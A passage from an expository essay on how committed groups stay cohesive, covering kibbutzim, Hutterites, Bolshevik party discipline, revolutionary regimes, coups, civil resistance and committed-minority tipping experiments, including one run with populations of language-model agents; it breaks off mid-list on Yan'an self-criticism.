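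By 2011, kibbutzim had lasted for a century, far longer than most American communes. *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off* (Abramitzky, 2011) explains why an economist would expect equal sharing to fail. It gives skilled members a reason to leave for higher earnings elsewhere, people with poor prospects a reason to join, and everyone who remains a reason to work less.

Kibbutzim experienced both brain drain and adverse selection. In *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, Abramitzky (2004) linked individuals' records from the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995. People who left a kibbutz for the city tended to have better economic prospects than those who stayed, and people who entered tended to have worse prospects than those who did not. Kibbutzim usually screened candidates through a trial period and a members' vote. This let them judge a candidate's character and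 work firsthand, but it couldn't make kibbutz life attractive to people with high earning power. A review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, published by the Bank of Israel, advises caution in generalizing from these twelve years to the movement's whole history.

A financial crisis tested how far ideology could keep people in kibbutzim. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily by the early 1980s, and inflation and high interest rates then left some much poorer than others. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2008) compared them and found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave. Members of richer kibbutzim had more reason to stay because they had more to lose by leaving, and these kibbutzim kept pay more equal. Ideology also helped preserve equality. A committed kibbutz could therefore ask its skilled members to give up some income, but how much they gave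 up depended partly on the kibbutz's wealth.

Many kibbutzim eventually began to pay members according to their work. According to a Cato Institute summary of research on the reform, members who worked inside the kibbutz now received wages similar to those of outsiders with the same jobs and skills. The kibbutz then taxed these wages to support older members and those with very low pay. Equal sharing had amounted to a 100% tax on earnings, whereas marginal rates after the reform ran from 20% to 50%. Stanford Magazine reported that poorer kibbutzim were more likely to make the change. One of them, Negba, had gone 15 years without a new member, then nearly doubled its membership after similar reforms.

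Economists also compared members' attitudes before and after kibbutzim reformed, using surveys that covered about 200 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2007. The reforms increased support for unequal wages and overtime pay, and reduced support for joint ownership. The kibbutz's shared beliefs thus came partly from its pay system, so leaders who relaxed that system for practical reasons also weakened the agreement that had supported it.

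### Prayer and cooperation

Sixteen kibbutzim are Orthodox Jewish, so they can be compared with the others, which have a similar economic life but different beliefs. Ruffle and Sosis asked members of both groups to play a game in pairs. Each player knew that his partner belonged to the same kibbutz, but not who the partner was. Each pair shared an envelope containing 100 shekels, and each player privately chose how much to take. If the two amounts totaled more than 100, both players got nothing. Otherwise each kept what he took, and the experimenters increased the remainder by half and divided it equally between them.

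If both players leave everything, each receives 75 shekels. As long as the two together take no more than 100 shekels, each shekel a player takes gains him a quarter of a shekel and costs his partner three quarters. A player who cares at least a third as much about his partner's money as about his own should therefore take nothing. The game measures the kind of restraint a kibbutz needs when everyone can use the communal cars and electricity without paying.

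Kibbutz members cooperated more than city residents. Sosis and Ruffle (2004) found in *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation* that, among kibbutzim that still shared their income, members of religious kibbutzim cooperated more than members of secular ones. Religious men who went to synagogue every day cooperated more than any other group. Religious men who went less often cooperated no more than religious women, whose tradition does not oblige them to attend communal prayer.

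These women and men lived in the same communities and had the same religion, so shared doctrine alone can't explain why the daily worshippers behaved differently. Regular prayer together may have built trust or reminded the men of their obligations to one another. Cooperative men may also go to synagogue more often. Ruffle and Sosis first proposed that ritual promotes cooperation, but the published version of *Does It Pay To Pray?* (2007) allows for selection as well as a causal effect. To separate the two, researchers would have to change how often people pray and see how much they take from the envelope.

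### Why Hutterite colonies divide

The Hutterites are a Christian group with roots in the sixteenth-century Anabaptist movement. They live mainly on the Canadian prairies and the northern plains of the United States, where each colony owns its farm in common and pays no wages. Members grow up with the colony's beliefs, wear its plain dress and eat in its dining hall. By the standards of the strictness model, Hutterites are exceptionally committed.

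Hutterites limit the size of their colonies. When a colony approaches roughly 120 to 150 people, it saves money, buys land elsewhere and builds a second colony. The leaders divide the families into two balanced groups. Commonly, both groups pack and then draw lots to decide which will move. Because nobody knows in advance where they will live, everyone has a reason to equip the new site properly and to divide the skills and equipment fairly.

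Colonies control their members largely through daily contact, gossip and admonition. A colony of 75 people contains 2,775 pairs who might know each other well, and a colony of 150 contains 11,175. As a colony grows, its members have more trouble noticing who is slacking, and a lazy worker has less reason to fear his neighbours' opinion. This would hardly matter if Hutterite devotion were complete, because members would work just as hard when nobody was watching. The practice suggests that even lifelong believers work harder when others can see them.

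Growth also creates rivalry over posts, like that among the Jesuits. A colony needs only one farm manager and one cattle manager, however many capable young men it has. Dividing the colony doubles the number of these posts, and dividing it by an agreed procedure makes it less likely that men without a post will form a faction and leave in anger.

The Hutterite size limit does not apply to all committed communities. An average kibbutz has about three times as many members as a colony about to divide. In a passage that Pollock quotes in *Kibbutz Research*, Abramitzky wrote that a kibbutz's size had no effect on whether it gave up equal sharing. He also thought that social ties helped prevent shirking and might be one reason kibbutzim stay relatively small. In Bader and colleagues' sample, larger communes survived better, but most communes in the sample had fewer than 20 members, and losing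 one family could ruin them.

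## The Bolsheviks and democratic centralism

The Bolsheviks, a faction of Russian Marxists under Vladimir Lenin, were illegal for most of the years from 1903 to 1917. Members had to hide their work from the police and often from one another, so unlike Hutterites, they often could not see whether fellow members were working. The Bolsheviks then took power, and communist parties elsewhere copied their organization. Lenin wrote down how such a party should work, so historians can compare his design with what its members did.

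### Lenin's design

In the 1890s Russian Marxists worked through local study circles of students and workers. Lenin described how these circles failed in *What Is To Be Done?* (1902). A circle would win some followers, print a leaflet and call a demonstration without any contact with circles in other towns. The police, who usually knew the leaders already, waited for evidence and then arrested them. One writer Lenin quoted thought a young agitator could work for four to six months before being arrested. The members were devoted, but they lacked training, secrecy and continuity, which shared goals do not supply.

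Lenin wanted a small core of full-time revolutionaries. The party would support a promising worker so that he could leave the factory, and would move him between towns to broaden his experience and help him evade the police. Lenin wanted trade unions and reading circles outside the core to be as large and open as conditions allowed.

Lenin also wanted sympathizers to do many small jobs, because people doing small jobs would be harder for the police to catch. Someone then had to coordinate the jobs. Lenin recalled a factory inspector who passed information to the revolutionaries but never knew whether it reached anyone who could use it. Part of his solution was a party newspaper, which he called a "collective organiser" in *Where to Begin* (1901) and compared to the scaffolding around a building. People who wrote for it, smuggled it and handed it out would have to stay in regular contact,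 and reading it would teach them to interpret events in the same way.

Critics called the design undemocratic. Lenin replied that German socialists could judge their leaders because those leaders acted in public, whereas a Russian revolutionary had to hide his identity from nine-tenths of the people who would vote on him. He argued that strict selection and "complete, comradely, mutual confidence" would have to replace elections, and added that real revolutionaries would stop at nothing to get rid of an unworthy member. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, he hoped to reduce the need for monitoring by choosing agents carefully and punishing betrayal severely.

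The police infiltrated the party despite its secrecy. Roman Malinovsky, a metalworker and gifted speaker, joined the Bolshevik Central Committee in 1912 and led the party's deputies in the Duma, the Russian parliament, while the police were paying him. When others accused him, Lenin defended him. The secrecy that protected the party from outsiders also hid the facts that members needed to check on a colleague.

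In *The Organizational Weapon* (1952, reissued in 1960), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied how parties of this type used their cadres, or trained members. He argued that training in doctrine and constant party work turned ordinary members into agents whom leaders could deploy. Leaders might place a few of them in a trade union, where they could win offices that others neglected by planning together and voting as a bloc. Blumer, in *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, praised Selznick for showing how communists sought control of crucial groups. Unity can thus help a coordinated minority outvote a larger but disorganized membership, although this account is not evidence of how often such attempts succeeded.

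### From debate to action

Democratic centralism is the Leninist rule of free debate before a decision and binding unity in carrying it out. Lenin explained it in 1906 in *Freedom to Criticise and Unity of Action*. His rivals, the Mensheviks, then controlled the Central Committee and wanted to limit criticism of party decisions at public meetings. As leader of the minority, Lenin defended "universal and full freedom to criticise", provided that it did not disrupt a definite action the party had decided on. His example was an election to the Duma, which some members wanted to boycott:

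1. Members argue for and against taking part, in the party press and at meetings.
2. A congress votes, and its decision binds every party organization.
3. Until the authorities announce an election, members may still criticise the decision.
4. During the campaign, nobody may call for a boycott or criticise the decision to take part.
5. Once the campaign is over, criticism can resume.

Democratic centralism suits people who share an end but disagree about means. Members can pool what they know by judging independently and voting, then act together on the majority's decision. This depends on honest debate, because if members repeat what a leader says out of fear or deference, the vote adds nothing to his judgement. It also depends on agreement about when an action begins and ends, since leaders who treat every policy as an action in progress leave no time for criticism. Lenin admitted that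 applying the rule would sometimes cause disputes.

### Divisions from 1903 to 1918

The Bolsheviks emerged from a split at the party's second congress in 1903. The delegates adopted a common programme with no votes against it, then divided over who could be a member. Lenin wanted every member to take part personally in a party organization. Julius Martov also wanted to admit people who regularly helped under the direction of one, and he won the vote by 28 to 22. Several delegates who had supported Martov then walked out over other matters, which gave Lenin a majority. He used it to cut the editorial board of the party newspaper, *Iskra*, from six people to three, and Martov refused to serve on the new board. Lenin's supporters became known as the Bolsheviks, from the Russian word for majority, and Martov's as the Mensheviks, from the word for minority. Their common programme did not settle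 who should edit the newspaper, and that dispute was partly a conflict between indexical goals.

Lenin's followers could also overrule him. In 1905 he wanted to expel the Mensheviks, but an all-Bolshevik congress refused, according to Bolshevik Tendency's *Party, Faction & "Freedom of Criticism"* (2021). The delegates offered the Mensheviks a place in the party if they accepted the majority's leadership and discipline, but the Mensheviks did not accept these terms.

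After the tsar fell in February 1917, a Provisional Government took office. Lenin returned from exile in April and, in his April Theses, demanded that the party oppose it and work for a government of soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. Lev Kamenev, an editor of the party newspaper *Pravda*, described the theses as Lenin's personal opinion, and the party's Petersburg Committee rejected them by 13 votes to 2. Lenin won over a party conference later that month, but the party's top leaders remained deeply divided, according to the historian Alexander Rabinowitch, writing for the World Socialist Web Site (2010).

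In October the Central Committee voted 10 to 2 for an armed rising. Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev voted against it, and Kamenev published their objections in a newspaper outside the party's control. This was a clear breach of democratic centralism, because it warned the government of the planned rising. Lenin called them strike-breakers and demanded their expulsion. The committee accepted Kamenev's resignation as a member but expelled neither man from the party. Within weeks of the Bolsheviks taking power, Kamenev was chairing the soviets' central executive committee.

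Early in 1918 the Bolsheviks had to decide whether to accept Germany's harsh peace terms at Brest-Litovsk. At a meeting of 63 leading members in January, 32 favoured a revolutionary war, 16 supported Leon Trotsky's proposal to stop fighting without signing a treaty, and only 15 agreed with Lenin that they should sign. The German army advanced again in February, and Germany then offered worse terms. Lenin threatened to resign, and the Central Committee accepted the terms by seven votes to four, with four abstentions. All three groups wanted the revolution to survive and spread. They disagreed about whether German workers would soon revolt and whether Russian soldiers would fight, and they could not settle either question through devotion to the revolution. The Left Communists, who wanted war, gave up their posts and attacked the treaty in their own newspaper, but they did not form a new party.

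### Discipline or openness in 1917

In Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017), Rabinowitch concluded that the party had changed from a small conspiracy into a mass organization with roots in factories and barracks, and that its branches could adapt their tactics to local conditions. Soviet historians had instead credited the victory of 1917 to a highly disciplined vanguard under Lenin's brilliant direction. Rabinowitch drew partly on the minutes of the Petersburg Committee's weekly meetings, which few scholars had used and which recorded a wide range of political views.

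Socialist Worker's *The party and the revolution* reports that the Bolshevik party grew from about 25,000 members before the February revolution to roughly 250,000. About nine in ten members had therefore joined within a few months and could not have been through the long training that Lenin wanted in 1902. Counterfire quotes Rabinowitch's book as saying that flexibility and responsiveness to the popular mood mattered "at least as much" as discipline, unity or obedience to Lenin. Resolute Reader (2025) quotes another passage from the book, in which he calls the party's unity and discipline "vastly exaggerated".

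Loose control both harmed and helped the party. In July the party's Military Organization encouraged soldiers towards an armed demonstration that the Central Committee considered premature. The government then arrested several leaders, and Lenin went into hiding. In September he wrote to the Central Committee demanding that it prepare an immediate rising. Its members disagreed with him and voted to keep only one copy of his letters. A more obedient party would have avoided the July mistake, but it might also have followed Lenin into a rising before it had enough support.

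Socialist Worker accepts that the party was open and decentralized but adds that it was still more united than its competitors. This reply is reasonable, because a party can argue openly and still act together better than its rivals, and victory depends partly on how well those rivals are organized. The Socialist Revolutionaries, who had far more support among peasants, split in two that autumn. One revolution cannot show how much openness and unity each contributed, and many people who debate the question today belong to socialist groups looking for a model of their own.

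### The ban on factions

In March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled against the Bolshevik government. The party had just spent months arguing over trade unions, with organized groups putting forward rival platforms. The Workers' Opposition wanted unions to manage industry. Another group, the Democratic Centralists, had complained since 1919 that the leaders were centralizing power and suppressing local initiative. The party's tenth congress ordered all such groups to dissolve. A secret clause allowed the Central Committee, meeting with the party's Control Commission, to expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. Lenin described the ban as temporary and rejected a stricter amendment as excessive, but the ban remained in force after his death.

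The ban on factions did more to prevent dissenters from coordinating than to prevent disagreement. A member could still object on his own, but if he agreed on a text with others, collected signatures or organized a slate of candidates, leaders could accuse him of forming a faction. He therefore had to decide whether to speak before he knew how many people would support him. The leaders did not have this problem, because the party's Secretariat influenced the appointment of local secretaries and could bring its own supporters together without calling them a faction.

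Karl Radek, a leading Bolshevik, told the congress that he would vote for the ban even though others might one day use it against him and his friends. When 46 prominent members protested in 1923 against how the leadership ran the party, the leadership condemned them for factional activity. By the end of 1927 it had expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev, who had both supported the ban.

Old disagreements also became dangerous. In *Lessons of October* (1924), Trotsky called the party's disagreements in 1917 profound and wrote that it would be "a miserable affair" to use them against those who had been mistaken, but he also reminded readers that Zinoviev and Kamenev had opposed the rising. The two men joined Joseph Stalin in publicizing Trotsky's own early quarrels with Lenin. Stalin later had most of the old oppositionists killed in the Great Terror.

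The ban on factions may have helped the leaders through the emergency of 1921, but it was not necessary for winning the civil war. The Bolsheviks had defeated their main opponents by the end of 1920, when organized groups still argued openly at party congresses.

### Doctrine as grounds for schism

Marxists believed that correct action depended on a correct analysis of society, so they could easily treat a disagreement about facts as a betrayal of principle. Trotsky's followers founded the Fourth International in 1938 as a rival to Stalin's international organization. After the Soviet Union invaded Poland and Finland in 1939, the Fourth International's American members argued over whether to keep defending the Soviet state. Trotsky still considered it a workers' state, though a degenerated one. Max Shachtman and his allies came to reject this view, and in 1940 about two-fifths of the American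 party left to form a new party. In 1953 the Fourth International split over whether its members should work inside the mass communist parties.

Democratic centralism can make such splits more likely because a minority that loses a vote must help carry out the winning policy, even if it thinks that policy will ruin the cause. In an ordinary party, it could keep campaigning for its own view. If the party is small and has no state posts to offer, members lose little by leaving. Personal rivalry also contributed to these splits, and it is hard to separate from doctrine when each leader sincerely believes that the movement needs him.

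Much larger organizations divided too. China and the Soviet Union became allies in 1950. In 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin and argued that communist states could avoid war with capitalist ones. Mao Zedong's Chinese party later condemned this as revisionism, the abandonment of Marxist principles. In 1960 Khrushchev withdrew Soviet experts from China, and in 1969 the two countries' troops fought on their border. Communists in India, Brazil and elsewhere split into rival parties, partly because of the dispute.

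The two governments' national interests also conflicted, and the Soviets were reluctant to help China build nuclear weapons. Doctrine was therefore not the only cause of the break, but it gave each side a reason to regard compromise as disloyal. Both also wanted to lead the same world movement. The popes had settled the Jesuits' disputes by backing the general, but the Chinese did not accept that any majority outside their own party could overrule it.

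### Regimes born in revolution

Ruling parties with revolutionary origins have been much less likely to collapse. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) started with 355 autocracies since 1900 and identified twenty that came from social revolutions, in which a mass movement violently overthrew the old regime and then radically changed society. Their statistics come from work with two colleagues, which The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) also describes.

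| | Revolutionary autocracies | Other autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in power | Nearly 40 years | 15 years |
| Lasted at least 30 years | 71% | 19% |
| Constant yearly risk of collapse that would give this result | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Revolutionary regimes also collapsed at less than half the annual rate of other autocracies with ruling parties, so a party organization alone does not explain their durability.

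Levitsky and Way argue that ideology matters mainly at the start. It leads revolutionaries to attack powerful interests at home and abroad, which provokes war. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or external war. If the regime survives, the threat holds its leaders together, largely because defeat would destroy them all. It also gives the regime a loyal army and police and helps it destroy rival organizations. They note that the Bolsheviks themselves had loose discipline at first. In Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, revolutionaries moderated their policies to avoid such a conflict and built less cohesive regimes.

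Twenty cases is a small sample, and Levitsky and Way's dates give the 71% figure only if one leaves out Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, where revolutionary governments fell within months. Including both lowers the figure to about 64%, although the comparison group also excludes regimes that fell this quickly. The sample contains only movements strong enough to defeat a state and omits the many equally fervent ones that never took power, so part of the regimes' later durability may come from strengths the movements already had.

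Cohesion is also hard to observe. Stalin and Mao carried out massive purges without causing a split, which Levitsky and Way take as a sign of strong cohesion. But fear would also keep officials silent, even if they no longer shared the leader's goals. A regime that lasts doesn't necessarily govern well either, since some of these regimes caused famines and mass killings. George Anderson, reviewing the book, noted how quickly the Soviet regime collapsed when Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms weakened the party.

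### Discipline in the Chinese Communist Party

Durable Leninist regimes still devote substantial resources to monitoring. Soviet officers worked under the criticism and direction of party officials, political assistants and even their own subordinates, according to RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966). Party leaders knew that this harmed morale and efficiency but accepted the harm to maintain control.

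The Chinese Communist Party publishes figures on its own monitoring. In 2025 its discipline inspectors and the state supervisors who work with them opened 1.012 million cases (Chinascope, *China Reports Record 1 Million Corruption Cases in 2025*, 2026) and punished a record 983,000 people, 10.6% more than in 2024 (CNA, *China punishes 69 senior officials, as anti-corruption drive deepens*, 2026). Yang (2026) reported that the inspection and supervision bodies also penalized 3,763 of their own staff that year.

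One commentary, Youshu's *They can't scrape the poison off fast enough* (2026), compared the total with about 7 million officials and concluded that 14% had received punishment. But most of the people punished were not officials. Liberty Times' *中國前3季90省部級高幹遭立案調查 比2024全年還多* (2025) gave this breakdown for the first nine months of 2025:

| Rank or group | People punished | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial or ministerial | 41 | Under 0.01% |
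| Department or bureau | 2,953 | 0.4% |
| County | 24,000 | 3.5% |
| Township | 84,000 | 12.4% |
| Ordinary officials | 90,000 | 13.3% |
| Rural, company and other personnel | 476,000 | 70.3% |

If the whole year had the same mix, inspectors would have punished about 290,000 of 7 million officials, or roughly 4%. About 730,000 people would have received party penalties, or around 0.7% of the party's roughly 100 million members.

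Some of these cases concern ordinary corruption, but others involve the gap between what leaders order and what officials do. From January to November 2025, the party punished more than 140,800 people for inaction, recklessness or deceit in carrying out policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's Enforcers Punished Nearly a Million in 2025* (2026). The party has admitted that its purges make many officials reluctant to act, so monitoring can produce some of the passivity that inspectors punish. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, has tried to reassure officials that he will tolerate honest mistakes.

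These figures are weak evidence about people who truly share a goal, because many Chinese join the party to advance their careers. They also count punishments rather than offences, so they can rise because conduct gets worse or because inspectors work harder. They therefore don't show whether officials became more obedient in the first nine months of 2026, when the number of cases rose to 800,000 from 789,000 a year earlier and the number of senior officials under investigation fell from 90 to 73, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官方公布1-9月纪检监察机关立案省部级及以上干部73人* (2026).

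## When organized minorities defeat majorities

When the Bolsheviks took power, party members were a tiny fraction of a country of well over 100 million people. The Italian political scientist Gaetano Mosca thought that organized minorities always rule. In a passage quoted on the site Quotewise, he wrote that a hundred men acting in concert will defeat a thousand who have no agreement among themselves. Each of the thousand faces the whole hundred alone, so the minority can deal with them one at a time. A hundred people can also reach an understanding more easily than a thousand can. Mosca inferred that the larger a community is, the smaller the proportion of its members who govern it.

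Force was only part of his explanation. As Mosca (1939), in *On the Ruling Class*, observed, every governing class tends to justify its power by some universal moral principle, and new beliefs can upset the habits of mind on which obedience rests. His argument therefore combines premises of different kinds:

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The minority acts together | Organization |
| Members of the majority cannot combine in time | Organization |
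| Small groups reach agreement more easily than large ones | Organization |
| Members of the minority share an understanding of what to do | Partly belief, though training, pay or fear can also produce it |
| Most people accept the principle that justifies the rulers' power | Belief that rulers and ruled share |

Only the fourth premise concerns unity of purpose within the minority, and a well-drilled mercenary company could satisfy it. One of Mosca's examples was the Janissaries, an Ottoman corps that Sultan Mehmed II filled mainly with kidnapped Greek boys. The boys learned their courage from the corps.

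### Group size

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson gave a reason why small groups act more easily than large ones. Someone will pay for a thing that benefits the whole group if his own share of the benefit exceeds the entire cost. Suppose draining a meadow costs £150 and is worth £1,000 to its owners in total. With five equal owners, each gains £200 and any of them would pay for the whole job, but with ten, each gains only £100 and none would. If one of the ten owned a quarter of the meadow, he would gain £250 and might drain it for everyone. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

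Studies have often found more collective action in larger groups, even though, by this reasoning, a few conspirators should act while a large, unhappy population waits. Seymour Spilerman found that the American riots of the 1960s were more likely in cities with larger Black populations, and that nothing else seemed to matter. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued that such findings make sense because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors.

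The disagreement depends partly on whether newcomers reduce each person's benefit. Newcomers who share a meadow of fixed size leave less for everyone else, but a person's freedom from a hated ruler is worth no less to him when others enjoy it too. Suppose one person in a hundred cares enough to start a protest alone. A group of ten has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a group of 500 about a 99% chance. Large populations may therefore have enough people willing to start, and the harder problem is whether anyone expects others to follow.

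### Coups and expectations

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats military coups as coordination games, in which people want to do what they expect others to do. It draws on data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Soldiers struggle to tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*).

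A simple calculation shows how this can help an unpopular minority. An officer believes that a coup will succeed with probability p, whatever he does himself. Ending up on the losing side would cost him L, and supporting plotters he dislikes would cost him c in conscience. He does better to join them if:

p > ½ + c / (2 × L)

If L is 10 and c is 1, an officer joins the coup once he thinks it has more than a 55% chance of succeeding. If every officer reasons this way, the plotters can win even though all the officers would have preferred the government. The plotters only need to persuade each officer that the others are joining.

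This is why coup plotters seize the main radio station, according to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Singh advises them to broadcast that they have already won and not to mention the justice of their cause. He called this "making a fact", Australian Outlook reports. Senior generals do it more convincingly than junior officers, and their coups succeed more often.

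Singh concluded that ideology does not matter once a coup has begun. The historian Danny Orbach disputed this in a review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), noting that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases came from Ghana and that his data began only in 1950. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and overthrow his government. Both they and their opponents believed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived. When news spread that he had survived, the plotters could no longer credibly claim that the whole army supported them.

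The calculation above can accommodate Orbach's objection. If c rises to 8, the officer joins only when he thinks the coup has more than a 90% chance of succeeding, and if c is 10 or more he never joins. If he knows that his colleagues feel the same way, he will also lower his estimate of p. Widely shared beliefs can therefore determine whether a coup succeeds even when every officer is trying to pick the winner.

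An organized minority can also fail because its shared doctrine gives someone outside the group the authority to stop it. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers led more than a thousand soldiers in occupying central Tokyo and killing political leaders. They regarded the emperor as divine and wanted to replace his advisers. When he ordered the army to suppress them, their senior allies could no longer support them, and their soldiers deserted.

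### Petrograd in October 1917

The garrison in Petrograd, the Russian capital, had more than 150,000 soldiers and could have overwhelmed either the Provisional Government or the Bolsheviks. Most of the soldiers did not want to fight for the government, which might send them to the front, but relatively few took part in the rising. Many regiments had agreed to recognize the Petrograd Soviet's Military Revolutionary Committee, which the Bolsheviks led. The committee placed commissars in military units and declared orders invalid without its approval.

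The committee could mobilize only armed factory workers known as Red Guards, sailors from the Baltic fleet and some of the garrison. Trotsky later estimated that at most 25,000 to 30,000 people took an active part. The government had perhaps 3,000 defenders at the Winter Palace, where its ministers were meeting, including officer cadets, Cossacks and a company of women soldiers. Many of them drifted away during the day. Cossack regiments elsewhere in the city were unwilling to come out without infantry beside them, so they too were waiting to see what others would do.

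Because most of the Petrograd garrison stayed in its barracks, the insurgents outnumbered the people prepared to resist them by roughly eight to one. They occupied bridges, railway stations and the telephone exchange with little fighting. On the morning of 25 October 1917 (7 November in the Western calendar), Lenin announced in the name of the Military Revolutionary Committee that the government had fallen. The ministers were still in the Winter Palace, and the insurgents did not arrest them until early the next day. Singh's data start in 1950, but the announcement was a clear case of what he calls "making a fact", which means convincing others that a takeover has already succeeded.

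Elections to the Constituent Assembly, which was to write a constitution, began less than three weeks afterwards. The Bolsheviks won about 24% of the national vote and the Socialist Revolutionaries around 40%. But the Bolsheviks received about 45% in Petrograd and roughly two-thirds of the soldiers' votes on the Western Front, compared with only about 15% on the distant Romanian Front. Lenin later argued that his party had overwhelming strength at the decisive places and moment.

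October is therefore a weaker example of Mosca's argument than the national vote suggests. The organized minority that took power was the largest party in the capital. Internal discipline can't have been the main cause, given the open dissent in the Central Committee. The government's lack of reliable troops mattered at least as much. After the seizure, the Bolsheviks still had to win most of the country. They dissolved the Constituent Assembly after a single sitting in January 1918 and then fought a civil war for nearly three years.

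### Risings that few people joined

The French revolutionary Auguste Blanqui had followers at least as committed as the Bolsheviks. His Society of the Seasons consisted of small cells whose members did not know who the top leaders were. On 12 May 1839 several hundred members broke into gun shops in Paris, briefly occupied the city hall and read out a proclamation. They expected Parisians to join them, but few did, and troops crushed the rising by the next day.

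Blanqui's men could act together, so they satisfied Mosca's first premise. However, the army and the National Guard, a citizen militia, could also act together, and they stayed loyal to the government. The secrecy that let Blanqui surprise the police also meant that ordinary Parisians had no reason to expect a rising or to believe their neighbours would support it. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, had spent months winning elections in factories, regiments and soviets, so people in Petrograd already knew the party had many supporters.

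Che Guevara arrived in Bolivia in 1966 with experienced Cuban fighters and never commanded more than about fifty people. Mario Monje, the leader of the Bolivian Communist Party, insisted on directing the war. Guevara refused, and the party withheld its support. Both men wanted a revolution, but each had the indexical goal of commanding it himself. Guevara complained in his diary that peasants were not joining. In April 1967 his force divided into two groups that lost contact and never met again. Bolivian soldiers captured him in October and shot him the next day.

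Guevara's confidence came from Cuba. Of the 82 men who landed there with Fidel Castro in 1956, only about twenty regrouped after the first battles, yet the government fell just over two years later. Castro also had an urban movement behind him and faced a dictator whose army lost the will to fight. Drawing a lesson from the small band alone ignores these conditions, which let it grow.

### How many people successful campaigns involve

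Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns were much larger, averaging about 200,000 participants compared with 50,000. They argued that size helps because a large and varied movement can disrupt the economy and has friends and relatives in the police and army, who become less willing to obey orders.

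Chenoweth later observed that almost no campaign had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain after 2011 were exceptions. Since 3.5% is still a small minority, the finding does not contradict everything Mosca said. But in a country of 50 million, it is 1.75 million people, far too many for a secret organization whose members all have the same training and beliefs. A movement that large has to accept people who agree on little beyond removing the ruler.

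Success has since become less common. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Nonviolent campaigns had also become smaller. At their peak they involved about 1.3% of the population on average, compared with 2.7% in the 1990s. Chenoweth suggested that movements had come to rely too heavily on street demonstrations and that governments had learned to divide them.

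The data have two limits as evidence against Mosca. They cover only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so they leave out coups and failures as small as Blanqui's and Guevara's. Singh's reasoning also implies that people join a movement when it already seems likely to win, so high participation may be partly a result of a government's weakness as well as a cause of its fall.

### Experiments with committed minorities

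In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues varied the size of committed minorities in an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of about 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of members saw a picture and earned money if they chose the same name for it. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced people who always used a different one. These people made up between about 15% and 35% of their groups. Minorities of roughly 25% or more converted the rest of the group, while smaller ones failed.

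A simple rule shows why the threshold can be so sharp. Suppose people in a large group meet at random, and ordinary members use the new name only when at least three of their last five partners used it. If 15% of the group are committed, a few others switch, and the new name's share of use levels off at about 20%. If 20% are committed, each person who switches makes further switches more likely until everyone has changed. The tipping point under this rule is about 17%.

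Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with populations of AI agents, where each population consisted of copies of one language model. An agent gained 100 points if it chose the same name as its partner and lost 50 if it did not. Its prompt told it to maximize its own score and did not mention a wider population. In the tests of committed minorities, agents could choose between only two names, and most populations had 24 agents.

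The tipping point varied from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The lowest was in a population of 48 copies of Llama-3-70B, where one committed agent was enough. The highest was with Llama-2-70b, where about 16 of 24 agents, a majority, had to be committed. Copies of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned one of the names even without committed agents.

Much of this variation came from the names. Individual agents showed no significant preference between "Q" and "M" at first, but they came to favour one as they played. In the Llama-3.1 population, 56% were choosing "M" by their third interaction. A committed minority therefore needed fewer agents if it promoted the name the model tended towards. Ashery and colleagues caution that the results depend on the model, the prompt and the names, and developers have since replaced all four models the study used.

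Changing a name in these games is much easier than taking power. Either name works equally well, so members of the majority lose nothing lasting by switching and gain as soon as they match their partners. They also meet only in pairs and can't organize a defence, so the experiments assume Mosca's second premise instead of testing it. The committed agents follow a fixed rule and never become discouraged, however many points they lose. In a real seizure of power, people may lose their land, posts or lives, and the old government can arrest the minority before it reaches a tipping point.

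## Purges and self-criticism among believers

An organized minority can act together only while its members trust one another. Some groups that had chosen their members for commitment lost this trust and turned on their own people. In Japan, the United Red Army killed 12 members in the winter of 1971–72. In the Philippines, communists killed about a thousand or more people in the 1980s while hunting for government spies in their own ranks. Both groups practised self-criticism, which Chinese communists had turned into a system in the 1940s.

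### Self-criticism in Yan'an

From 1942 to 1944 Mao's party ran a Rectification campaign at Yan'an, its wartime base in north-west China. The party had grown from about 40,000 members in 1937 to about 800,000 in 1940, and its leaders barely knew many of the newcomers. Mao wanted to give members a common outlook and to strengthen his authority over rivals trained in Moscow. The method had four steps:

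1. **Study.** Members read a set of 22 documents and discussed them in small groups.
2. **Written confession.** Each member wrote an autobiography that covered his family, past associates and political errors, and often had to rewrite it.
3. **Group examination.** Colleagues questioned him about the account and pressed him to explain any gaps.
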